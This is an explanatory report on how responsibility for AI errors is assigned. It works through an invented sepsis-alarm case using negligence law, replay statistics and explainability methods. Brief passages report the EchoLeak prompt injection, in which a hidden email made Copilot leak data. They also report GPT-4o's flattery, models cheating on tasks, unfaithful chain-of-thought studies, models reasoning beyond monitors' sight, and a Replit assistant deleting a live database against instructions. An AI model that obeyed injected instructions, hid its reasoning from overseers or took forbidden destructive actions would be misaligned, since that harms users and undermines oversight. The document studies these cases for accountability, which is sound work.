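# Assigning responsibility for AI errors when performance is uncertain

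## What it means to be responsible for an AI system's error

When an AI system makes an error that harms someone, a court, a regulator, an accident investigator or a company's risk committee may have to decide who is responsible. An error here is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the task people deployed the system for, such as a missed diagnosis or a false accusation of fraud. The decision draws on moral philosophy and on the law of negligence and defective products. Both developed around tools whose behaviour people could roughly predict, but people often know much less about how an AI system will behave.

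In an invented case, a hospital uses an alarm system that reads patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and alerts staff to signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company that built it tested it on the records of 200 patients who had developed sepsis at other hospitals, and it missed 20 of them. The hospital first used the system on its general wards and later extended it to maternity, although the test records included no maternity patients. One night a maternity patient develops sepsis, no alarm sounds, the doctor on duty sees other patients first, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. The company says it could not have known that the system would miss this patient, and the hospital says it could not have known that the system might work worse in maternity. The doctor, whose screen does not show the system's reasons, could not have known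 that it had missed a case.

These excuses may all be true, but they concern different things. The company's excuse is performance uncertainty, the gap between the error rate measured in tests and what anyone knows about the error rate in use. Twenty misses in 200 is a rate of 10%, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 15%. This makes it unclear how much risk the company sold and the hospital accepted. The hospital's excuse is based on distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Pregnancy changes a patient's normal pulse and blood pressure, so the 10% figure may be accurate for the general wards but badly off for maternity. The doctor's excuse is based on opacity, meaning that nobody, including the developer, can reliably explain why the model produced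 a given output. If nobody knows what caused the alarm to stay off, it is hard to say whether different training data or a trial in maternity would have saved the patient's kidneys.

### Cause, role and blame

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing over an accident often shift between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The broadest is causal responsibility, which requires only being *a* cause of the harm. The paper suggests counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. This test is broad enough that, in the hospital, the extension to maternity, the missed detection and the doctor's absence from the bedside could all pass it.

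The alarm system itself could also be causally responsible for the error, but not legally or morally responsible. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so nobody can sue one. Porter and colleagues hold that such systems cannot bear moral responsibility either, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. An inquiry that concludes only that the AI got it wrong has therefore identified a cause of the error, but not anyone who is accountable for it.

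Responsibilities can also be the tasks and duties that come with a role. The doctor is responsible for the ward all night, whether or not anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that such a duty has to be achievable. For example, nobody can realistically expect a driver to take over from a self-driving car in an instant. If a hospital installs an alarm because its staff cannot watch everyone, and then expects the doctor to catch whatever the alarm misses, it may have given the doctor an impossible duty.

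Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral blame beyond a cause and a role: the person had enough control over the action, and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. Most philosophers think it doesn't excuse him if the ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the instruction booklet unread.

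Philosophers dispute how far back that reasoning can go. Some argue that John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant. If he wasn't, they look for an earlier choice that meets the same condition, and they conclude that people are rarely to blame. Their opponents point to a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy despite having had no conscious thought of the allergy. The opponents' view is much easier to apply to a hospital, whose managers may never have consciously considered pregnancy when they approved the extension, but could have looked up which patients the tests covered.

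Accounts of responsibility also differ on what a person has to foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict view, on which John must have believed that this kind of injury might follow. A looser view requires only that he believed someone might get hurt. Neither view requires anyone to foresee which person will suffer, which considerably weakens the company's excuse. It could not have identified this patient in advance, but it knew from its own tests that the system would miss about one in ten sepsis patients. The hospital has a stronger excuse, at least on the strict view, if it did not suspect that the system might fail in maternity in particular.

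Automation makes both conditions harder to meet. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that control is missing where no human approves a system's decision, and knowledge is missing where nobody can predict it. If that holds for everyone involved, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. The argument is strongest for a single output considered in isolation. People still controlled the decisions to sell the system and to switch it on in maternity, and someone who cannot predict a particular output may still know fairly well how often outputs are wrong.

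Someone who is not to blame for an error may still owe others an explanation. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish culpability from accountability, the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others. A blameless doctor may owe the patient an explanation of why nobody came, but be unable to give one because the AI system is opaque.

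### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Legal liability has its own conditions. In England and other common-law countries, the main route to compensation for someone who has no contract with the party at fault is negligence, meaning liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to establish four things:

- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
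- The defendant breached that duty, by doing less than a reasonable person in the same position would have done.
- The breach caused the harm.
- The harm was a reasonably foreseeable consequence.

Opacity causes the most difficulty in proving causation. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the usual test as whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. The claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that it would not have. The conduct in question is the breach, which is a separate event from the AI's error. If the breach was extending the alarm to maternity without a trial, the patient has to show that a trial would probably have revealed the problem and led the hospital to prevent the injury. Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than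 it sounds, since even a very unlikely harm can qualify, though *Acting with AI* (2026) objects that foreseeing AI failures in general does not settle how several parties should share the fault.

Lawyers differ on how well these rules will cope. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored expert group, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026 and found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not cover them, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission had been more guarded a year earlier, warning that there may be harms for which no person is liable. But the taskforce also expects gaps where claimants struggle to prove causation by autonomous systems, the Law Gazette reports.

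Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. *The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025), a review of machine learning in construction, notes that strict liability traditionally covers defective products and inherently dangerous activities. In a product case, the claimant still has to prove a defect, which means showing that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or, on another test, that its maker could reasonably have reduced the risks of its design. Because a defect claim concerns the product rather than anyone's conduct, a company that took every reasonable precaution would defeat a negligence claim but could still lose a defect claim.

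Proving the defect is not simple either, because one missed patient is very weak evidence. An alarm that misses one patient in ten will miss patients even when it works as its developer described, so the question becomes whether people were entitled to expect something better. In England, the patient's claim might fail before a court reaches that question. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that the taskforce thinks software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods". The same model inside a bedside monitor would probably fall under the Act. The Law Commission is reviewing this distinction.

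### Developer, deployer and operator

Most parties to these disputes are developers, deployers or operators. A developer is the organisation that builds or trains the system, here the company. A deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the hospital. An operator is the person who works with it when the error occurs, here the doctor.

Several firms may have a hand in developing one AI system. The Law Commission describes a plausible supply chain for a medical diagnostic system: one firm trains a general model, another adapts it to the diagnostic task, a data company prepares the examples, and a software house writes the program around it. The hospital almost certainly owes its patients a duty of care, but if it used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably, a patient may be unable to show that it breached that duty. Whether the firms further up the chain owe the patient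 anything is less clear. Courts have held distant parties responsible before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the producer of a bottle of ginger beer with a snail in it had to answer to the consumer, and the retailer did not. With AI, however, a party's distance from the patient does not show how much control it had over the system. The hospital can switch the system off but had little say in its design, while the data company never deals with patients and may have shaped the system's behaviour more than anyone.

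Developers can narrow the dispute by stating their system's intended operating conditions, meaning the settings, inputs and users for which they say it works. If the company had written "general adult wards only", the hospital would probably bear more responsibility for errors that occurred after it extended the system to maternity.

### Why learned behaviour matters

An older alarm would have followed rules that a person wrote, such as "sound if the pulse passes 130 and the temperature passes 38.5°C". When such an alarm fails, an investigator can compare its behaviour with the rule. Either the program departed from the rule or the rule was bad, and in both cases a person wrote the faulty part.

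Machine learning removes that point of comparison. Developers run a program on many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that such models learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". So nobody wrote down what the alarm should do with this patient's readings. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of military procurement, concludes that buyers therefore cannot easily specify the behaviour in advance.

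The developer measures how well the system performs by trying it on a sample of cases and counting the errors. The result is an estimate of reliability, which the American National Standards Institute defines as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period "in a specified environment". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses that definition and stresses that the same software can be reliable under one pattern of use and unreliable under another. This was already true of ordinary programs, which have always contained unforeseen bugs. But with a learned system, the sample is often nearly all the evidence the developer has, and there is no written rule to consult for cases unlike those in the sample.

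In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST also notes that the data may not represent the setting where people use the system, and that testers may struggle even to determine what to test. A later NIST publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, ExecutiveGov reports. The company's 90% is its system's accuracy on a fixed test set, but the hospital needed a figure for accuracy across its own patient population.

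An error by a learned system is therefore not necessarily a malfunction. When a company discloses a 10% miss rate and a hospital accepts it, they have agreed beforehand that some patients will go undetected. That decision can be reasonable if nurses without the alarm would miss more, so the error alone is poor evidence of fault.

### The order of questions

A decision-maker therefore has to work back from the error to people's conduct, and the order of the questions matters because each answer limits the next. Porter and colleagues begin with cause because both liability and moral responsibility require it, though they accept that an investigator could begin with roles instead.

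1. What happened, and why? The system may have failed to detect the sepsis, or it may have detected it and the alert never reached the doctor. If the kidney damage would have happened even with prompt treatment, a negligence claim for that damage ends here.
2. What did each party know about the error rate beforehand? The company had its 20 misses in 200. Whether it passed that figure on to the hospital is a separate matter.
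3. Had conditions changed since the tests? If maternity patients differ in ways that affect the alarm, the 10% figure is weak evidence about this patient.
4. What could each party have foreseen from where it stood? The company, the hospital and the doctor had different information, so the answers may differ.
5. Did each party take reasonable care in light of that? A foreseeable harm does not prove carelessness, because a party may have foreseen the risk and done everything reasonable to reduce it.
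6. If more than one party fell short, how should they divide responsibility? The company may have tested too narrowly and the hospital may have extended the system too casually, and neither failing cancels the other.
7. If nobody fell short, who bears the loss? In English law, unless a contract provides otherwise, harm without fault typically "lies where it falls", in the words of Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Here it would fall on the patient.

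## Establishing what the system did and what caused the error

At first, the patient's lawyers in the hospital case know only that no alarm sounded. The model may have missed the condition, the hospital's paging software may have lost the alert, or a laboratory result may have arrived late, so that the model scored an incomplete record. Each possibility points to a different organisation, so an investigator has to establish which one occurred before asking what anyone should have foreseen.

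### Securing the records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need after an error by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases. Most of the list applies to other AI systems too. For the hospital it would look roughly like this:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What an investigator loses without it |
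|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Developer | The ability to test the system that made the error, since the current version may behave differently |
| Full input, including standing instructions and any documents the system looked up | Deployer for patient data, developer for many of the instructions | The difference between a bad judgement and a missing reading |
| Settings, such as the alert threshold and the degree of randomness | Whoever runs the model | A realistic replay, since the error may recur too often or too rarely |
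| Logs of the surrounding software | Deployer and its suppliers | The difference between an alert that never existed and one that never arrived |
| The model's output and any written reasoning | Whoever runs the model | Everything except people's memory of the output |
| What the operator saw and did | Deployer | The difference between a doctor who ignored an alert and one who never got it |
| Later updates | Developer | Whether the fault was new, and whether someone has since repaired it |

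Some of these records may disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A patient with kidney damage may well take more than 30 days to consult a lawyer. The lawyer therefore usually starts by demanding that everyone preserve the records they still have. A duty to keep logs helps only if it existed before the error.

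EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish the cause of an error without logs. Researchers found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described the attack. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, outsiders still cannot tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a genuine request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They also cannot tell why the software around the model didn't filter out the email or the reply. Without that information, they cannot judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

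Even complete records may not be enough to establish what caused an error. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the system but could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. A month later, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, traced this to an edit in the standing instructions. Those instructions are ordinary text that people can read and compare with the previous version, whereas the effects of training are spread across the model's weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

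Public collections of past incidents are a poor substitute for records of the case itself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) finds that general collections rarely capture how a failure happened. It assembles 487 records of its own, including 336 in which a generative AI system acted. Of those 336, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, but the paper warns that this share reflects how the cases were collected. An investigator can use such a registry to find similar failures, which may bear on whether the error was foreseeable, but not to estimate how often systems fail.

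Much about the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, remains in dispute while the records are closed. US officials cited in the press said that the strike, on 28 February 2026, was American. That was the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform powered by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also mentions staffing cuts, so the headline overstates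 the evidence. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The platform reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. "Over-reliance" is a claim about the people using the system, and it could be true even if the software worked as designed. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know what the platform recommended, which images it used and what its users checked.

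### Replaying the case

With good records, an investigator can run the event again, which is impossible after most accidents. If the hospital's alarm is a simple program that turns readings into a risk score, the same readings should give the same score every time. But if the company built the alarm on a language model that also reads the nurses' notes, the same patient record might produce an alert on one run and none on the next.

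Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely text, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random picks. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely text, yet outputs can still differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly higher if the computer starts with 0.1 + 0.2 than if it starts with 0.2 + 0.3. A server that handles many customers at once may change the order depending on how busy it is. When two pieces of text are almost tied, the rounding difference can determine which one the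 software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

A replay would go roughly as follows:

1. Restore the model version, surrounding software and settings from that night, along with the full input.
2. Run the case once with the original seed, if the log has it. A matching output is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.
3. Run it many more times with new seeds and count how often the error recurs.
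4. Change one thing, such as the model version, and repeat the count.

Ezell and colleagues note that replaying a system's run may require access to confidential code and to the model itself, perhaps on the developer's premises. Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on what a tool returned at the previous one. If the agent takes a different path during the replay, the recorded tool responses no longer fit and someone has to simulate the tools.

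Suppose the investigator replays the hospital case 200 times and the alarm stays silent in 3 of them, a rate of 1.5% with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. The system can therefore miss this patient without a dropped reading, a broken pager or tampering, but it would usually have raised the alert.

The 1.5% and the company's 10% miss rate measure different things. The company tested 200 different patients, whereas the replay runs one patient's case 200 times, so it doesn't measure how the alarm performs on maternity patients in general. The replay also doesn't show why the three runs failed or whether anyone was careless. A developer might have had no practical way to remove the last 1.5%, or might have been able to remove it easily by running the model three times on every patient and alerting if any run did.

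The replay also doesn't prove that the original silence was one of these rare failures. Suppose the investigator initially thought there was a 5% chance that the hospital's network dropped a reading that night, and that a dropped reading would silence the alarm 60% of the time. If a dropped reading and a rare failure are the only possible explanations, the silence raises the chance of a dropped reading from 5% to about 68%, because the alarm so rarely stays silent when it receives every reading. A low rate of silence in the replays is therefore a good reason to check whether the reconstruction has left something out.

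A small number of replays can be misleading. If the true error rate is 1.5%, an investigator who runs the case 20 times has a 74% chance of never seeing the error. Replaying with different settings can be just as misleading. If a single choice between "alert" and "no alert" decides the outcome, replaying at a temperature of 0.5 when the original was 1 would reduce the error from about once in 67 runs to about once in 4,300, and the company could truthfully report that it had been unable to reproduce the problem.

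Comparing versions takes even more runs. Suppose the previous version of the alarm never misses the patient in 200 replays. This is only weak evidence against the update, because if the two versions were equally prone to the error, all three failures would still occur in the new one about 12% of the time by chance. If each version were replayed 2,000 times and the new one failed 30 times and the old one 10, a gap that large in the same direction would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand.

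### Explanations as evidence

Replays measure how often an error occurs, but a court will usually want to know why it occurred. An expert might offer a feature attribution, which divides the model's score among its inputs. One common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much adding each one changes the score. For example, a high pulse or low blood pressure alone might leave a risk score unchanged, while the two together raise it by 60 points. The method would then assign 30 points to each. If the pulse had been normal, the score would have fallen by all 60 points, but a judge could reasonably take the attribution to mean that it would have fallen by only 30.

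Attributions also depend on the comparison the expert chooses. If the model adds half a point for each extra heartbeat per minute, a pulse of 100 contributes 10 points compared with an average general-ward patient at 80, but only 5 compared with an average maternity patient at 90. The hospital's expert and the company's expert could choose different comparisons and reach different attributions, even if both calculated correctly.

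Counterfactual tests are closer to the legal question. The expert changes one input, reruns the model and sees whether the output changes. But many different changes may alter the output. For example, a patient alarm that stayed silent might have sounded if the patient's pulse had been ten beats higher, if the laboratory had reported an hour earlier or if the hospital had set a lower threshold. All three can be true, and which one the expert presents affects who appears responsible. Some altered records also describe patients who could not exist, so the model's output for them is little evidence of what caused the error.

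A bigger problem is that the alleged fault may lie outside the inputs. If the complaint is that the company trained the alarm without maternity patients, changing this patient's pulse cannot test it. The company would have to retrain the model with maternity records included, probably several times, because training involves chance.

Many language models also write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before answering. This text can be useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. But the chain of thought is also a model output, and it may leave out something that affected the answer.

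To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

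Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Across 10,276 answers that changed to match a hint, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Models acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer, and 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The figures also depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double the earlier result. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers in a second way raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

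The most useful result for an investigator may be the gap between the reasoning and the final answer. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that users see. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. A hospital that saves only what appeared on the doctor's screen may lose most of the evidence about what influenced the model.

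*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests are too harsh because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, though its experiments used fairly small models. It also points out that a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its answer. The first argument matters less in a liability case than in a general assessment of the model. The written steps may be accurate as far as they go, but if they omit a nurse's note reading "infection unlikely" that tipped the decision, they leave out the influence the parties are arguing about.

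It is safer to treat the written reasoning as a source of hypotheses and test them. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning, which can show whether a hint changed the argument at one step or gradually biased all of it. In the hospital case, the investigator could delete the nurse's note and replay the case another 200 times. If the alarm then sounds much more often, the note affected the result, regardless of the written reasoning.

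There may be less of this reasoning to test in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, even when they would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A separate test on a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. Doctors make many bedside decisions in far less time, so a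 model might make such decisions without leaving a written record of its reasoning.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats working out what happened in an incident as part of oversight, alongside watching systems while they run. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. That is probably right where the model's written reasoning would have been the main evidence. But replays and counterfactual tests do not depend on the model's account, so when that reasoning is missing, access to the model itself matters more.

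### The probability of causation

Sometimes the only good evidence is about groups of patients. Suppose the company carelessly released an update without testing it, and the alarm's rate of missed diagnoses rose from 4% to 7%. Among 10,000 patients with sepsis, the updated alarm misses 700. The old version would have missed 400, so the update accounts for 300 extra misses, but nobody can say which 300. The probability of causation is the chance that a particular miss would not have happened without the fault:

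(rate with the fault − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fault = (7% − 4%) ÷ 7% = 3/7, or about 43%

A court that requires causation to be more likely than not will reject all 700 claims if it has only these figures. The company then pays nothing for the 300 misses it caused. The probability exceeds 50% only when the fault more than doubles the error rate. If the update had raised the rate to 9%, the probability would be 5/9, or 56%, and all 900 patients would meet the court's standard, including 400 whom the old version would also have missed.

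English courts have accepted harsh results of this kind. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for five days. With prompt treatment he would have had a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability, but the House of Lords awarded nothing for the loss of that chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of ten years' disease-free survival from 42% to 25%. He also lost, although two of the five judges would have compensated him.

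The 43% is reliable only if the patients before and after the update were similar and nothing else relevant changed at the same time. The claimant must also be typical of the group, with nothing in the record to suggest that the update mattered more or less for this patient. The rates must be accurate too. If each came from 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the probability of causation would run from about 17% to 61%, which includes the legal threshold. The formula covers only the missed diagnosis, so the patient still has to show that prompt treatment would have saved the kidneys.

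The assumption most likely to fail is that the fault never prevents errors. Software updates often fix some cases and break others. If the update correctly detected 100 of the 400 patients whom the old version would have missed, then 300 of the 700 misses would have happened anyway and the update caused the other 400. The probability of causation is then 4/7, or 57%, and every claimant passes the test. The overall rates are still 4% and 7%. Without the assumption, those rates are compatible with any probability from 43% to 100%.

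Investigators can often check this for software, but never for a drug or a toxic chemical. If the company still has the old version, it can run all 700 records through both versions and see which patients the old one would have detected. If the system gives the same output every time, this nearly answers the question for each patient. If its output varies, repeated runs give a miss rate for each patient. Suppose the new version misses our patient in 75% of runs and the old one in 1%. The formula then gives a probability of about 99% that the update caused the miss, again assuming the update never prevents a miss for this patient. The group figure of 43% would be irrelevant to this claim. A claimant who would lose with only the published rates could therefore win if their lawyers obtain the old version.

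### How common-law courts deal with missing proof

A claimant who cannot show exactly what went wrong may be able to rely on the accident itself as evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man passing a warehouse. The court allowed an inference of negligence because the defendants controlled the bags and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people take proper care.

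This helps with some AI errors much more than others. Suppose a court initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the company was careless. If a careful company's alarm misses 4% of patients and a careless company's misses 7%, one miss raises that chance only to about 30%. If instead the alarm stopped working for the whole ward, and this happens to 1 in 10,000 careful companies and 1 in 100 careless ones, the chance rises from 20% to about 96%. The control condition is also difficult to apply, because the company, the hospital and a software supplier may each have controlled part of the system.

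The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), addresses causation. It starts from the ordinary "but for" test and holds that the difficulties caused by opacity are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other areas, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The statement does not bind courts but is likely to influence them. The taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

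That is fair about the arithmetic, since the same problem arose in *Hotson* decades before language models. It is less convincing about access to evidence, because the defendant may control the old version, the logs and the only computers able to run the replay. Legislation can go further than the common law here by compelling disclosure or letting courts presume causation.

The final statement also discusses material contribution to damage, a doctrine that courts have used mainly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. It applies when several parties' breaches of duty each contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then only has to show that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the doctrine could not apply to AI, and the law firm Mills & Reeve describes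 it as an option where the "but for" test is not practical.

*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and the other run by an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push pollution above a threshold. On those facts alone, each plant might pass the "but for" test, because without its waste the river might have stayed below the threshold. The doctrine is more clearly needed if there are three plants and the waste from any two would have been enough. Each plant would then fail the test, because the other two would have caused the harm without it, although together the three plainly caused it.

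Something similar could happen in the hospital. Suppose kidney damage becomes permanent after five hours without treatment, and the silent alarm, a late laboratory report and a shortage of nurses each add three hours. No single delay is long enough to make the damage permanent, but removing any one would still leave a delay of six hours. If each delay resulted from a breach of duty, material contribution could make all the parties at fault liable.

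It would help the 700 patients in the update case much less. The old version either would have missed a given patient too or would not have, so the update and the old version's weaknesses do not combine into a single harm as the three delays do. A 43% chance that the update made the difference does not prove that it contributed. The patients' best hope is to obtain the old version and run their own records through it.

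## Working out what error rate was known before deployment

After establishing what went wrong, an investigator asks what each party knew about the risk when it sold the system or switched it on. Most of that knowledge comes from tests. The company in the hospital case had to make four assumptions to estimate the miss rate for future patients from its 20 misses in 200: that the 200 were a fair sample of the patients the alarm would monitor, that one miss did not make another more likely, that hospitals would run the same version with the same settings, and that someone had correctly identified which patients had sepsis. A mistake in any of these assumptions can matter more than the sample size.

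Even if the assumptions hold, the company can only place the miss rate between about 7% and 15%. More testing narrows this range slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. With 200 misses in 2,000 patients, the range would be about 9% to 11%. The number of misses in any future group also varies by chance. The hospital should expect about 10 to 33 misses among its next 200 patients with sepsis, so a count of 30 would be weak evidence that the company had misstated the rate.

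### When a test finds no errors

A test without a single error still leaves room for a fairly high error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests without an error, the upper bound is 0.3%, so the result is consistent with up to 3,000 errors in a million uses.

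That figure is a limit on what the test can rule out, and the system may make far fewer errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.3% would still pass 1,000 tests without an error about one time in 20. The test result therefore supports neither the company's saying that it knew the system was free of errors nor a claimant's saying that the company knew there would be 3,000 of them.

By the same rule, a developer needs about 30,000 error-free tests to support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a catastrophe. Aviation and nuclear engineers also analyse in advance how their systems can fail.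 This is harder with a learned model, which has few separately designed parts whose failure rates an engineer could combine.

Two common practices make an error-free test weaker evidence than it looks. A developer may produce 1,000 test questions by rewording 100 scenarios ten times each. If the system either handles every wording of a scenario or fails on all of them, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. A developer may also test several versions and report only the best. If it tests 14 versions that each have a true error rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one passes 1,000 tests without an error is about 51%. An investigator should therefore also ask for the results of the discarded versions.

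### What an average leaves out

Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases overall, but in only 60% of cases from a group that makes up a twentieth of the total. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 500 errors. The group accounts for 500 of the cases, and the system gets 200 of those wrong, so a twentieth of the cases produces two fifths of the errors. The system is right almost 97% of the time for everyone else. The overall figure of 95% is accurate, but people in the small group face an error rate of 40%.

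The developer may not have noticed. A random test of 200 cases would include about ten from the group, with perhaps four errors, and four errors in ten are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Measuring the group's rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 of its cases. A random test would need about 7,400 cases to include that many, so deliberately sampling from the group would take far less testing.

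A system can also appear to perform badly on a group by chance. If a claimant's expert divides the test cases into 20 groups after an accident and applies the usual 5% significance test to each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear unusual even if the system works equally well for all of them. A comparison is better evidence if it was planned before anyone saw the results or if there is a medical reason for it. There would be a medical reason to compare pregnant patients with others, but the company's tests included no maternity patients, so breaking down the results would not have shown how well the system worked for them.

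An average error rate also counts all errors equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that most failures by AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Such a deletion matters far more than a hundred badly formatted dates. They therefore leave their safety measure out of their overall reliability score, because good average behaviour could hide a small chance of disaster.

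### Repeated and chained tasks

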